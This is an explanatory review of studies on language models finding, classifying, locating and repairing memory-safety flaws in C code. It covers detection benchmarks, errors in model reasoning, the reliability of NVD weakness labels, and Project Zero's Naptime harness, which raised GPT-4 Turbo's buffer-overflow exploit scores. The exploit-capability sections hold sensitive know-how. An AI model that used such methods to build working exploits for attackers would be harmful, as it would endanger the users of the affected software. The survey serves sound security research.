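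*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether newer models still do this. The first test used 64 pairs from SVEN, all involving use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. The models saw only the function, as in the 2024 tests. GPT-5.5 was right 60% of the time, GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Sonnet-5 were each right 59% of the time, and Gemma-4-26b, a much smaller model from Google, was right 46% of the time.

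The pairs show a larger difference from GPT-4 Turbo than this result, which on its own suggests hardly any progress. Hu and colleagues report each model's accuracy, its rate of false alarms and the share of pairs in which it called both versions vulnerable. The remaining figures can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| Model and test | Both right | Both wrong | Same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|
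| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, function only (Steenhoek and colleagues) | 18.9% | 13.7% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with context and new scoring (Li and colleagues) | 37% | about 3% | about 60% |
| GPT-5.5, function only, use-after-free (Hu and colleagues) | about 25% | about 5% | about 70% |

GPT-5.5 labeled the two versions differently no more often than GPT-4 Turbo had. When it did, the labels were correct about five times out of six, compared with 58% of the time for GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and the 2026 sample is small, but this looks like a real improvement, even though it barely shows up in average accuracy.

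GPT-5.5 is a successor to GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI had already introduced its safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, yet it scored only 60% on isolated functions. The test therefore barely separates poor models from strong ones, and GPT-4 Turbo's 52.9% in 2024 is weak evidence that it lacked ability. However, its failures on real files that included some of the context suggest that it was not good at detection.

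The explanations were still unreliable. Security experts who read the responses found that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with claims that were made up or impossible to verify from the code. Sonnet-5 often cited outside knowledge, such as a CVE it had supposedly recognised, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

Some of the unverifiable claims also stem from missing context. Sonnet-5 labeled one Linux function safe, and its stated reason was that the kernel (the core of the operating system) always calls that function with valid data. Hu and colleagues correctly object that nothing in the code supports this. But it seems harsh to call this a failure of reasoning, because an expert shown only that function, as the model was, would also have to assume something about its callers.

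Hu and colleagues then ran a larger audit with six models, including Sonnet-5 but none from OpenAI. Each model had to fill in a structured record of its reasoning, listing the relevant variables, what the program does to them and their resulting states. Checks that were mostly automatic compared the record with the code to find contradictions. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. For example, the checks found incorrect state changes in 39% of records in both groups, and conflicts between the reasoning and the final verdict in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of the others.

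Hu and colleagues conclude that the models react to code that looks dangerous and then invent reasons for their verdict. There is some good evidence for this. All six models called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, and the audit found errors in 98% of the records for those functions. But if faulty reasoning caused the wrong verdicts, it should be more common behind them than behind correct ones, and there was hardly any difference. The stated reasons may have little to do with how a model reaches its verdict, as Hu and colleagues believe, or many of the errors may be slips in filling in a demanding form. On either explanation, a 2026 model's correct verdict that an isolated function is vulnerable is still poor evidence that it has found the flaw.

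## Naming the type of weakness

Whether naming a flaw's type requires more understanding than answering "vulnerable" depends on what the model reads. Researchers use "CWE classification" for two tasks. In one, the model reads a short public description of a known vulnerability and picks the matching CWE type. In the other, it reads the source code. GPT-4 Turbo named the official type for 72% of descriptions, while GPT-4 scored only 20% in an early test on code.

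### Naming from a description

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 random CVE entries from 2024, taken from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST publishes CVE entries with their CWE types and severity scores. Every model got the same prompt, with instructions to act as a cybersecurity expert, justify its choice briefly and end with the CWE number. The prompt contained no solved examples or list of possible answers, so the model had to choose among over 900 categories from memory. The table also shows results from two other tasks in the benchmark.

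| Model | Official type named | Multiple-choice questions | Average error in severity (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 71.0% | 1.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 54.1% | 1.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% | 1.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.91 |

The descriptions often contain the answer, which makes getting 72% right out of 900 categories less impressive than it sounds. Alam and colleagues give the example of CVE-2018-15506, whose description includes the phrase "vulnerable to an XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack". The right answer is CWE-611, "Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference". MITRE's guidance shows how to find it by typing the phrase into the catalogue's search box, which works because the entry lists "XXE" as another name. MITRE advises ignoring the rest of the description, which covers what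 an attacker could do with the flaw. A model that has memorized the catalogue can make the same match without understanding how the attack works.

The words in a description are often enough to identify the type of weakness, without any knowledge of software. In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, Mosievskiy (2026) trained a basic classifier that uses only counts of single words and pairs of words. It chose the right one of 205 types for 84.9% of descriptions, though it did much worse on rare types. The descriptions were also easier than CTIBench's, because Mosievskiy kept only entries where the official label matched one from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

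This may explain why GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 by only 4.8 points. With 1,000 entries, the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small compared with their 16.9-point gap on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions. If naming a type from its description took much reasoning, the stronger model should have led by more. Both models probably knew the names of the common types and made mistakes on vague descriptions and debatable labels. The smallest model did much worse, perhaps because it couldn't reliably remember which number goes with which name.

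The models don't seem to have memorised the answers. The 2024 entries appeared after the models' training data ended, and when Alam and colleagues repeated the test with entries from 2021, four of the five models did slightly worse. Models recalling official labels should have done better on the older entries.

The severity task used the same kind of description. The standard score, CVSS, combines eight judgements about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system. The models made the eight judgements and a program calculated the score. All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it. They were fairly good at judging how an attacker reaches the system, but worse at judging the privileges the attacker needs and the damage to data. Alam and colleagues suspect that the descriptions often leave those details out. An error of 1.3 points can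 move a flaw from "medium" to "high" and change which flaw a company patches first.

### Naming from source code

A model that reads only code can't rely on a phrase like "XXE attack" to identify the weakness. Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Vulnerability Detection, Classification, and Repair*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on C and C++ functions from Big-Vul, an older dataset with many duplicates. They told the models that each function was vulnerable and listed the possible types. GPT-3.5 named the right type 13% of the time and GPT-4 20%, while much smaller models trained for the task reached 62% to 65%. GPT-3.5's severity scores, when it had only the code, were off by 1.84 points on average.

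Fu and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models lacked the security expertise for this work and needed further training in it. But the comparison favoured the specialised models, which had trained on 80% of Big-Vul and so could learn its labelling habits and benefit from its duplicates. *VulDetectBench* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only 54% of Big-Vul's vulnerability labels are accurate. A function wrongly labelled as vulnerable has no correct weakness type, and only a model that has learned the dataset's habits is likely to guess the recorded one. GPT-4's 20% therefore probably understates its ability, though it's hard to say by how much.

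Dozono, Gasiba and Stocco (2026), in *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment*, tested models available in mid-2024 on 189 vulnerable and 189 safe pieces of code in five programming languages. They checked each piece by hand and covered only the 25 types of weakness on a list of the most dangerous ones. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.63 averaged across types when the prompt listed the 25 types, but it scored about 0.20 when the prompt didn't list them.

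Dozono and colleagues call the better prompt "few-shot", which normally means the prompt includes solved examples. Theirs contained only the names of the 25 types, so the gain came from narrowing the choice, though some of it may also come from the scoring. Without the list, GPT-4o scored lower overall than in any single language, where its scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. This can happen if the average counts every stray label as an extra type with a score of zero. The list didn't help CodeLlama, a pair of smaller coding models from Meta, whose scores stayed at around 0.08.

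Even a model with a modest score can help someone who doesn't know the catalogue. Dozono and colleagues built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o into a code editor and gave it to 11 professional developers. Another 11 could search the internet but could not use a language model. Both groups tried to identify the flaw, if any, in six short pieces of code. The developers with the tool had a median accuracy of 100% and took about 10 minutes, while the others had a median accuracy of 33% and took about 25 minutes. Six examples are too few to show how well the tool would work on a real project.

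Liu and colleagues narrowed the choice further by giving models five options: the correct type, a broader type that includes it, two unrelated types and "no vulnerability". The correct type earned one point and the broader type half a point, so random guessing would average 30%. GPT-4 scored 93%.

| Test | Possible answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dozono and colleagues, without a list | The whole catalogue | GPT-4o: F1 of 0.20 |
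| Fu and colleagues | A list from a dataset with 91 types | GPT-4: 20% |
| Dozono and colleagues, with a list | 25 types or "not vulnerable" | GPT-4o: F1 of 0.63 |
| Liu and colleagues | Five options | GPT-4: 93% |

Much of the rise from 20% to 93% comes from the difference in how many wrong answers the tests included as options, so it would be wrong to read it as an improvement in the models. The tests also differ in other ways.

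The mix of flaws also raised GPT-4's score on the five-option test. Six types made up 369 of the 500 questions, including operating-system command injection, where a program lets user input become part of a system command, and path traversal, where input leads the program to files it should not open. Code with these flaws tends to have distinctive features, such as a call that runs a system command, and GPT-4 answered almost all of these questions correctly. Its score on the other 131 questions works out to about 74%. It scored 62% on null-pointer flaws and 50% on integer underflow, where a calculation drops below the smallest number the program can store, though only eight questions covered underflow.

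Some of the results for other models contain errors. Liu and colleagues also report a lenient score, which gives a full point for naming the broader type and so should never be lower than the strict score, but it is lower for four of the 17 models.

### A name without a location

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to find the lines of code responsible for the flaw, using 100 programs from real projects that were also in the naming test. They scored the overlap between the lines a model gave and the correct ones. GPT-4 scored 24% or 27% for the root cause, depending on the measure, and 13% or 18% for the line where the flaw takes effect. On integer underflow, it never gave a correct line for the root cause.

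They conclude that the models judge code mainly by its general features and don't grasp how the particular flaw works. The test doesn't fully prove this, because picking one of five options is much easier than picking the right lines from a long program, and the prompt told the models to reply only with code, which left no room for reasoning. A better test might have narrowed the gap between the two tasks. Still, GPT-4 could often get credit for naming a flaw's type without being able to point to the flaw.

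### How reliable the official labels are

All of these scores depend on an answer key, and many tests take theirs from NVD. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, audited the labels of 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software, disclosed between 2017 and 2026. They didn't train their tool on the official labels, since it would have learned the same mistakes. Instead, it worked as follows:

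- GPT-5.4-mini read the description, public advisories, the repair and the code, then summarised the cause of the flaw, the conditions that trigger it and its effects.
- It compared this summary with similar summaries of the 842 CWE types that MITRE allows as labels, and chose the closest.
- If the choice differed from the official label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the evidence could support the official label.
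- Two of the researchers then reviewed every label that the tool had flagged as contradicting the evidence.

The official label matched the tool's choice exactly in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4%, the two labels differed but both were defensible, often because one was broader. The tool was wrong in 15.3% of cases, and the evidence contradicted the official label in the remaining 3.6%. Human reviewers confirmed 434 of these 564 flagged labels as mistakes, or 2.8% of the whole sample.

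The exact-match rate of 49.7% understates the quality of the tool's labels, which are often vague but seldom wrong. About 16% of the vulnerabilities had an official label that MITRE discourages or forbids, such as "Improper Input Validation", which is too vague to be useful. The tool couldn't choose those labels, so an exact match was impossible. Excluding those vulnerabilities raises the rate to about 59%.

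The most common mistake was to label a flaw by its result. In one case, encryption software could reuse a number that must be different for every message, which can let an attacker recover a secret key. The official label was "Exposure of Sensitive Information", although CWE has a specific type for reusing such a number. Another common mistake was to choose a closely related but wrong type. The description of a flaw in the text editor Vim mentioned only a "heap buffer overflow", and the official label was an out-of-bounds write. The crash report showed that the program had read, not written, past the end of the buffer.

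The wrong label in the Vim case affects the two jobs differently. The description doesn't specify whether the program reads or writes, so a model that is given only the description can get the point by guessing "write". A model that correctly works out from the code that the program reads will lose the point.

If the official label was the best one in every case where the tool was wrong, but in none where both labels were defensible, a perfect labeller would agree exactly with NVD in about 65% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72% on CTIBench, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different vulnerabilities. An imperfect model can still beat a perfect one on such a test. Nong and colleagues point out that a classifier working from descriptions may pick up the same surface cues that led to the original label, so it can get credit for repeating a mistake.

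Ambiguous labels also make models harder to compare. Suppose 30 of 100 entries have two defensible labels. If one model prefers broad types and matches the official label on 20 of them, while an equally knowledgeable model prefers specific types and matches 10, their scores differ by ten points. Mosievskiy trained a small language model that scored 75.6% on CTIBench, or 86.5% when a type directly above or below the official one in the catalogue also counted as correct. The 10.9-point gain is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Under the stricter scoring, the model matched only 24% of the entries labelled as out-of-bounds writes, mostly because it gave more specific answers, such as a stack or heap overflow.

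The problem is worse for some types than for others. In the audit, official labels for cross-site scripting, a common website flaw, matched exactly 89% of the time, compared with 47% for out-of-bounds writes and 22% for use-after-free flaws, which are both memory flaws. A test made up mainly of website flaws will therefore tend to produce higher scores than one made up mainly of memory flaws, even if the model understands both equally well.

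### Classification in 2025 and 2026

Scores on CTIBench have risen since 2024, but model size has not been the main factor. Mosievskiy estimated from published charts that Google's specialised security model Sec-Gemini v1, announced in April 2025, scored about 86%. Mosievskiy's own model, which has 125 million parameters and took about four hours to train on a single graphics card, scored 75.6%. That is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's score and about the same as the 75.3% scored by a Cisco security model 64 times as large.

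Letting a model search the catalogue makes a larger difference. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on matching CVE descriptions to CWE types. In the best setup, the model restated the description in the catalogue's vocabulary and then searched for matching entries. Every model scored at least 0.91 out of 1, including Llama 3 8B. From memory alone, GPT-4o scored 0.08 and GPT-5 scored 0.15. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72% from memory on CTIBench, so these low scores probably reflect how *CTIConnect* asked or marked the questions. The high scores with search are a little suspicious too, given how many official labels are debatable. The questions may have been unusually clear-cut, or the search may have returned catalogue entries that named the vulnerability as an example.

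Nong and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 100 vulnerabilities for which two researchers agreed that the official label was right. With a single prompt, Claude 4.6 Opus named the exact type 74% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 46%. When GPT-5.4-mini could gather more evidence and compare candidate types one by one, as in the audit, it reached 85%, or 92% if defensible alternatives count. This harness raised its score by 39 points, more than the 28-point gap between the two models with a single prompt. At this accuracy, a model can usefully draft labels for people to check, one of the uses Nong and colleagues propose.

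A correct label is little evidence that a model could exploit the flaw. When a model classifies a CVE description, someone else has already found the vulnerability and worked out what it does. A label such as "out-of-bounds write" doesn't identify the line at fault or the input that reaches it. To build an exploit, an attacker also has to determine how far the write goes and what the program keeps in that part of memory.

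## Reasoning about memory

To tell whether a C program writes past the end of a buffer, a reader has to know how big the buffer is when the write happens and how far the write goes. The code may not state either number. The size could depend on user input, and the length of the write on something else. A model that only reads the code has to work out both by following the program step by step.

A model also has to keep track of when memory is in use. Hu and colleagues treat a block of memory as being in one of three states: not yet allocated, allocated or freed. Using a freed block is a use-after-free flaw, and freeing it again is a double free. A pointer holds the address of a block, and a memory leak occurs when the program loses its last pointer to a block it hasn't freed. Several pointers can hold the same address, so freeing the block through one of them makes the others unsafe to use.

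Code can run in a different order from the one in which it is written. Steenhoek and colleagues give the example of a loop that moves from a class to its parent class near the end of each pass. If the class has no parent, the pointer is now null, meaning that it points to nothing, and the program fails when the loop's condition tries to read from it. That read is two lines above the assignment that makes the pointer null. A single check after the assignment fixes the flaw.

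Sometimes a single operator determines whether code is safe. The positions in a sixteen-character buffer are numbered 0 to 15, so a loop that writes while the position is less than 16 is safe. If the condition is "less than or equal to 16", the loop writes one character past the end of the buffer.

### What went wrong in 300 explanations

Steenhoek and colleagues divide detecting such flaws into three steps: locating the relevant statements, understanding what they do, and connecting the facts. In the loop example, a model has to find the assignment and the read, recognise that the parent can be null, and infer that the loop's condition runs again after the assignment.

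Three of the researchers marked the errors in 300 responses from 14 models about 100 programs. They found no error in 44% of the responses. In 43%, the model failed to locate or understand a statement in the code. In 9%, the model contradicted itself or drew a conclusion that didn't follow. About 10% had other problems, such as describing code that wasn't there.

| What the response explained | Responses that got it wrong |
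|---|---|
| Bounds or null checks | 80 of 159 (50%) |
| String operations | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Arithmetic | 8 of 96 (8%) |
| Pointer operations | 9 of 147 (6%) |
| Allocating and freeing memory | 4 of 81 (5%) |
| Array positions | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The models seldom misread pointers, which have a reputation as the hard part of C, but they got half of the safety checks wrong. In one case, a function looked up a table entry through a pointer called `lineinfo`. Line 2 safely handled the case where the pointer was null, and line 5 used it. StarChat, an openly available chat model, reported that line 5 used the pointer without a check, even though the check was three lines earlier in one of the shortest functions in the dataset. However, StarChat was among the weakest models in the study and gave both versions of a function the same verdict in 86% of pairs.

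Steenhoek and colleagues point out that such checks follow predictable patterns, which developers and simple analysis tools recognise easily. One possible reason for the models' trouble is that a check, unlike a pointer operation, has to be understood through its effect on other lines. To see why line 5 is safe, the reader has to notice that the program never reaches it with a null pointer.

The 50% figure probably exaggerates how often models misread checks in general, because the researchers examined only responses with the verdict "vulnerable". Suppose 100 responses discuss a check that makes a function safe. In 80, the model reads the check correctly and answers "safe", and in 20 it misreads the check and answers "vulnerable". Only those 20 would enter the sample, so the measured error rate would be 100% instead of 20%. For the same reason, the analysis can help explain false alarms but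 not missed flaws.

A model that overlooks a check in the code can still reason logically to a false alarm, so the low rate of faulty logic doesn't show that the models were good at connecting facts.

### Larger models, more code and marked checks

To find out what would reduce these failures, Steenhoek and colleagues then compared different sizes of the same or closely related models, from 1.3 billion to 45 billion parameters. Larger models made errors in their explanations at similar rates to smaller ones, just as size had made little difference to detection scores. Larger models did follow instructions better. The smallest version of Code Llama often analysed one of the solved examples in the prompt instead of the function in question, which the largest never did.

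More training on code hardly helped. Code Llama, which Meta made by training its general model Llama 2 further on code, scored 52.6% on detection, compared with 51.2% for Llama 2. Training models to follow instructions made no substantial difference. Fine-tuning a small StarCoder2 on PrimeVul made it worse on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, and only 1.2% better on one with unequal numbers.

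These results are weaker than they look, because a test on isolated functions could easily have missed a real improvement. The similar error rates in the explanations are better evidence that model size didn't help, though the comparison left out the strongest models of the time.

The most direct cure was to mark the checks. An analysis tool found where each pointer might become null, where the program checked it and where the program used it. The researchers removed the tool's mistakes by hand and put the rest into the prompt in plain English. They also told the model how to proceed:

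1. Find the pointers that are likely to be null.
2. Find where the program uses them.
3. Discard any use that a check protects.
4. Call the function vulnerable if any use remains.

With this help, three open models (Code Llama, MagiCoder and Mistral) made 15% to 70% fewer errors about checks. They still missed 23% to 67% of the checks the prompt pointed out, and their detection scores did not improve significantly. Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that other failures, such as not working out how variables relate to each other, kept the scores from improving.

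### Too little execution data, or no debugger?

Steenhoek and colleagues blame the shortage of training data about running programs. The simplest version of this explanation, that poor knowledge of execution was the main obstacle, doesn't fit the scores well. GPT-4 Turbo scored 68.7% on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, while StarCoder scored 34.2%. But the two models scored within a point of each other at detecting vulnerabilities in real functions.

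The gap was much larger on short, simple functions, where GPT-4 scored 66% and StarCoder 42%. Knowledge of execution may help when the code is short and complete. But other factors must matter too, because DeepSeek-Coder scored 67% on the simple functions and only 49.9% on CRUXEval.

The other explanation is that evaluators made the models work out without tools what a debugger would have shown them. A debugger pauses a running program and displays its memory. The models in this study couldn't run anything, and each response was limited to 512 tokens, or perhaps 400 words, which left little room to track several variables through a long function. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer-overflow tests jumped once it had a debugger and room to reason, which is strong evidence that such limits can hide ability.

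A lack of tools explains the misread checks less well. A model can see that line 2 handles a null pointer without a debugger. Tools would help most with arithmetic, but models got it wrong in only 8% of the responses that discussed it, and some models overlooked checks even when the prompt listed them. A debugger also shows what happens with only one input at a time, which doesn't prove that a check covers every input.

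A lack of tools therefore seems to explain wrong sizes and positions in memory well, but missed checks poorly. Missed checks look more like a failure to follow how one line of code affects another. More data about running programs might have fixed that, but none of the 2024 comparisons tested it.

### Repairing the flaw

Writing a repair requires some understanding of the flaw, and a model can't get it right half the time by guessing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Vulnerability Repair in C/C++ Code* (2024), Zhang, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to repair 223 pieces of real code. The prompt defined the type of weakness and marked where the code needed changing, so the models didn't have to find the flaw. The researchers compared each answer with the real repair and checked it by hand.

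| Type of flaw | GPT-4 repaired | Claude repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 16 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Null-pointer use | 9 of 41 | 6 of 41 |
| Use-after-free | 6 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Double free | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Integer overflow | 4 of 46 | 2 of 46 |
| Reading or writing outside a buffer | 1 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Copying without checking the size | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

GPT-4 repaired 16.5% overall and Claude 11.6%. Without the leaks, the figures fall to about 10% and 6%.

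Memory leaks were easy to repair because the fix usually involves only local variables. In one example, a Linux driver allocated memory with `usb_alloc_urb` and forgot to free it after an error. GPT-4 added a call to `usb_free_urb`, a name that didn't appear in the code it was given. The repair was correct, but a model could produce it by knowing that "alloc" goes with "free". The markers also surrounded an empty space exactly where the missing line belonged.

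Zhang and colleagues attribute 151 of GPT-4's 187 failures, and 130 of Claude's 198, to information missing from the snippet rather than to bad reasoning. In one use-after-free case, the real repair freed two pieces of data that did not appear in the snippet, so a model could hardly have written it without remembering the project's code.

Missing context may explain even some failures that the researchers attribute to misunderstanding. In one example, a function adds a character to a buffer and enlarges the buffer when it is full. The actual fix enlarges it one character sooner. Zhang and colleagues say that GPT-4 misunderstood the buffer's limits, but the function as printed never writes past the end. The extra space matters only if other code writes to it, and the snippet contains no such code. The score of 1 in 66 on buffer errors is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 didn't understand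 buffers.

GPT-4 could often use a missing fact once the researchers supplied it. In another case, it had stopped an integer overflow but introduced a leak, because its new error path didn't free a block of memory. When the researchers told it to free that block after an error, it added the right line, though the hint contained nearly the whole answer. In the use-after-free case, the hint gave shortened names for the two pieces of data, and GPT-4 used those names in the code that freed the data instead of the names in the real repair.

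Reasoning models did not immediately solve the problem. *SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on repairing memory flaws. Each model had ten attempts per prompt, and a repair counted as successful if any attempt passed an automatic code check and the project's own tests. The models repaired only 3% to 37% of the flaws in real programs. By 2026, agents were far better at repairing vulnerabilities in general. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 193 of 230 real vulnerabilities on *PatchEval* (2025), though that benchmark is not limited to memory flaws.

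### Memory errors in 2025 and 2026

Later studies classify errors differently, so we can't tell whether the 50% figure for misread checks has gone up or down. But they show that newer models still make mistakes about memory when they only read code, including failures to notice flaws that the 2024 analysis left out.

*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives a simple example of an AI agent misjudging memory safety. The agent examined a loop that reads through text from a chosen starting position and stops at the marker at the end. It declared the loop safe because the loop would always stop at the marker. That is true if the loop starts before the marker, but if it starts beyond the end of the text, the first read is already out of bounds.

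This kind of oversight seems to be common. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports 273 cases in which 14 models missed a memory-safety flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 judged what went wrong in each. In 186 cases (68%), the model had not accounted for an unusual input or situation. In another 77 (28%), it had identified the flaw but then dismissed it, often by arguing that the problem wouldn't arise in practice. Eight cases involved other kinds of incorrect reasoning.

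Neither explanation from 2024 fully accounts for these misses. A model can interpret every line correctly and still fail to check what happens if the starting position is too large. A debugger would confirm the problem only if the model first came up with such an input to test.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also find that models accept a plausible reason as proof. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro by itself and inside two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which could search the whole project. One test case was a use-after-free flaw in Linux's Bluetooth code. All three setups called this code safe in each of three runs, and made essentially the same mistake each time by assuming that an object must still be valid if the program could release a lock on it.

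Zhao and colleagues therefore took part of the decision away from the model. Their system, LeanGuard, works roughly as follows:

- An ordinary program lists the dangerous operations in a function and anything that might protect them.
- The language model removes entries that don't belong and adds missing ones.
- The system matches each dangerous operation with the protections that cover it.
- Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms which operations have protection. Any other operation counts as a possible flaw.
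- Fixed rules weigh this result against the model's own verdict.

The table shows the share of real flaws that each setup found, first without LeanGuard and then with it.

| Type of flaw | Model alone | In Codex | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 26% → 39% | 32% → 51% | 48% → 57% |
| Double free | 30% → 55% | 23% → 38% | 21% → 42% |
| Null-pointer use | 72% → 89% | 74% → 84% | 74% → 84% |

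Access to the whole project helped with use-after-free flaws but not with double frees. LeanGuard helped in every case, which suggests that the model is weak at tracking memory and that an external tool can do some of that work. However, even with LeanGuard, the model still missed about half of the use-after-free and double-free flaws. The null-pointer results are less impressive than they look, because about 41% of the alarms from the model alone were false, and LeanGuard did not reduce that share.

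*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts still rested on wrong reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the flawed one as "good practice", so a developer who followed its advice would have left the flaw in place. The 30.3% rate is lower than in the studies of explanations described earlier, partly because Lu and colleagues supplied the surrounding code and required the models only to name the right cause, not to get every step right.

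The structured audit by Hu and colleagues comes closest to the step-by-step analysis of 2024, because it checks each claim about what the program does to memory. In 31% of the records, the model tracked a variable but left out something the program did to it. In 28% of 777 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, the checks found wrong state changes in the records for both versions, so the flaw itself can't have caused those errors. These checks appear reliable, since they caught every such error the researchers planted. The checks for whether a model had noticed two pointers to the same block were unreliable, and the researchers left them out of these results.

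Newer agents are at least good at finding the relevant code, and most of their misses don't seem to come from failing to find it. In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two agent harnesses and recorded which parts of a project they opened. On 100 vulnerabilities with hand-marked key statements, the agents had opened 95.6% of those statements when they detected the flaw and 87.2% when they missed it. However, an agent can open a file without paying attention to the important line, and one unread statement can be enough to make it miss a flaw.

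Sun and colleagues also hid all irrelevant code from the agents, which improved their results only slightly. When they gave a model the relevant code directly, adding a harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's F1 score by 11.7% but slightly lowered GPT-5.5's. The stronger model could apparently use the code just as well without a harness. This comparison doesn't separate reading code from running it, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 would gain from testing its ideas on a live program.

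## Exploit tests, and what tools and repeated attempts changed

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand measured how much GPT-4 Turbo gained from testing its ideas on a live program. They ran the same models with and without tools on two sets of exploit tests that Meta had published two months earlier, and varied the number of attempts. This comparison is unusually informative because most others from the period also changed the model or the tasks. The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests is well supported. The other well-known result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the second set, was partly due to a mistake in the tests.

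### Meta's four types of test

Bhatt and colleagues wanted tests that a leading model could sometimes pass but could not have memorised. Their programs are about 100 lines long and resemble small capture-the-flag puzzles. The model reads a program and must supply an input that puts the program in a particular state. The test software then compiles the program, runs it on the model's answer and records a score between 0 and 1, according to Meta's documentation for the tests, *Vulnerability Exploitation*.

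| Type of test | What the input must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| String puzzle (C, Python, JavaScript) | Meet a list of conditions, such as a certain length or number of vowels | Share of conditions met |
| SQL injection (Python) | Meet some conditions and also slip a command into a database query to change a stored value | 1 or 0 |
| Buffer overflow (C) | Overrun a buffer and set a nearby number to a required value | 0.5 for changing the number, 1 for setting it correctly |
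| Advanced memory corruption (C, C++) | Trigger a memory flaw, such as an integer overflow | 1 or 0 |

The string puzzles represent the part of exploit writing in which an input has to pass a program's checks, though they contain no vulnerability. A generator picks a hidden string and writes a program that tests for some conditions the string meets.

Partial credit inflates the scores on the string puzzles. Bhatt and colleagues give an example puzzle with 20 conditions, including that the string contains a vowel and is not a palindrome. A typical password with uppercase letters, lowercase letters and a digit would meet at least 11 of them and score at least 0.55. GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 0.66 on the string puzzles, only somewhat better than an arbitrary password would score.

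Scores were far lower on the tests that involved a real flaw. Most models scored 0 on both buffer overflow and SQL injection. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 0.2 on SQL injection and 0.05 on buffer overflow. Because the tests allowed half marks, the 0.05 could mean that the model fully solved one program in twenty or half solved one in ten.

Bhatt and colleagues concluded only that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Models that were better at programming had done better on the tests, and the researchers expected exploitation skill to grow with general coding ability.

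### The same tests with a debugger

Glazunov and Brand liked the tests because success was unambiguous, but they objected to how Meta had posed the questions. The tests didn't rule out tools, since Bhatt and colleagues had meant them to work with any kind of system, but Meta had tried only models on their own.

Project Zero had been building its own harness since mid-2023. The team called it Naptime, because it might let them take naps while it did their work. It gives the model four tools:

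- The code browser shows the source of a function or variable and where else the program uses it.
- Python lets the model calculate exactly and build precise inputs.
- The debugger works on any input and at any line that the model chooses.
- The reporter lets the model give up or declare success. If it declares success, a separate controller checks whether the program really reached the required state.

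A model could take up to 16 steps per attempt. Before using Naptime, Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's original test to make sure they got similar results. They tested only models they knew could use tools. The table shows the buffer overflow scores.

| Model | No tools, Meta's result | No tools, repeated | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
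| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved even more than its scores suggest. In the repeated test without tools, every success by every model earned only half marks, so GPT-4 Turbo fully solved none of the programs in up to twenty attempts at each. With Naptime, it fully solved all of them within ten attempts.

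Tools are particularly useful for this task. To set the number correctly, a model has to know exactly how far the input must reach and how the computer stores a given number as four bytes, and it can find out both with Python and a debugger. Most people would also fail if they had to work this out in their heads.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same tools and gained almost nothing, so the tools helped only a model that could use them. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model in Naptime has to request the right code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, and that smaller models had trouble doing all of this reliably in one attempt.

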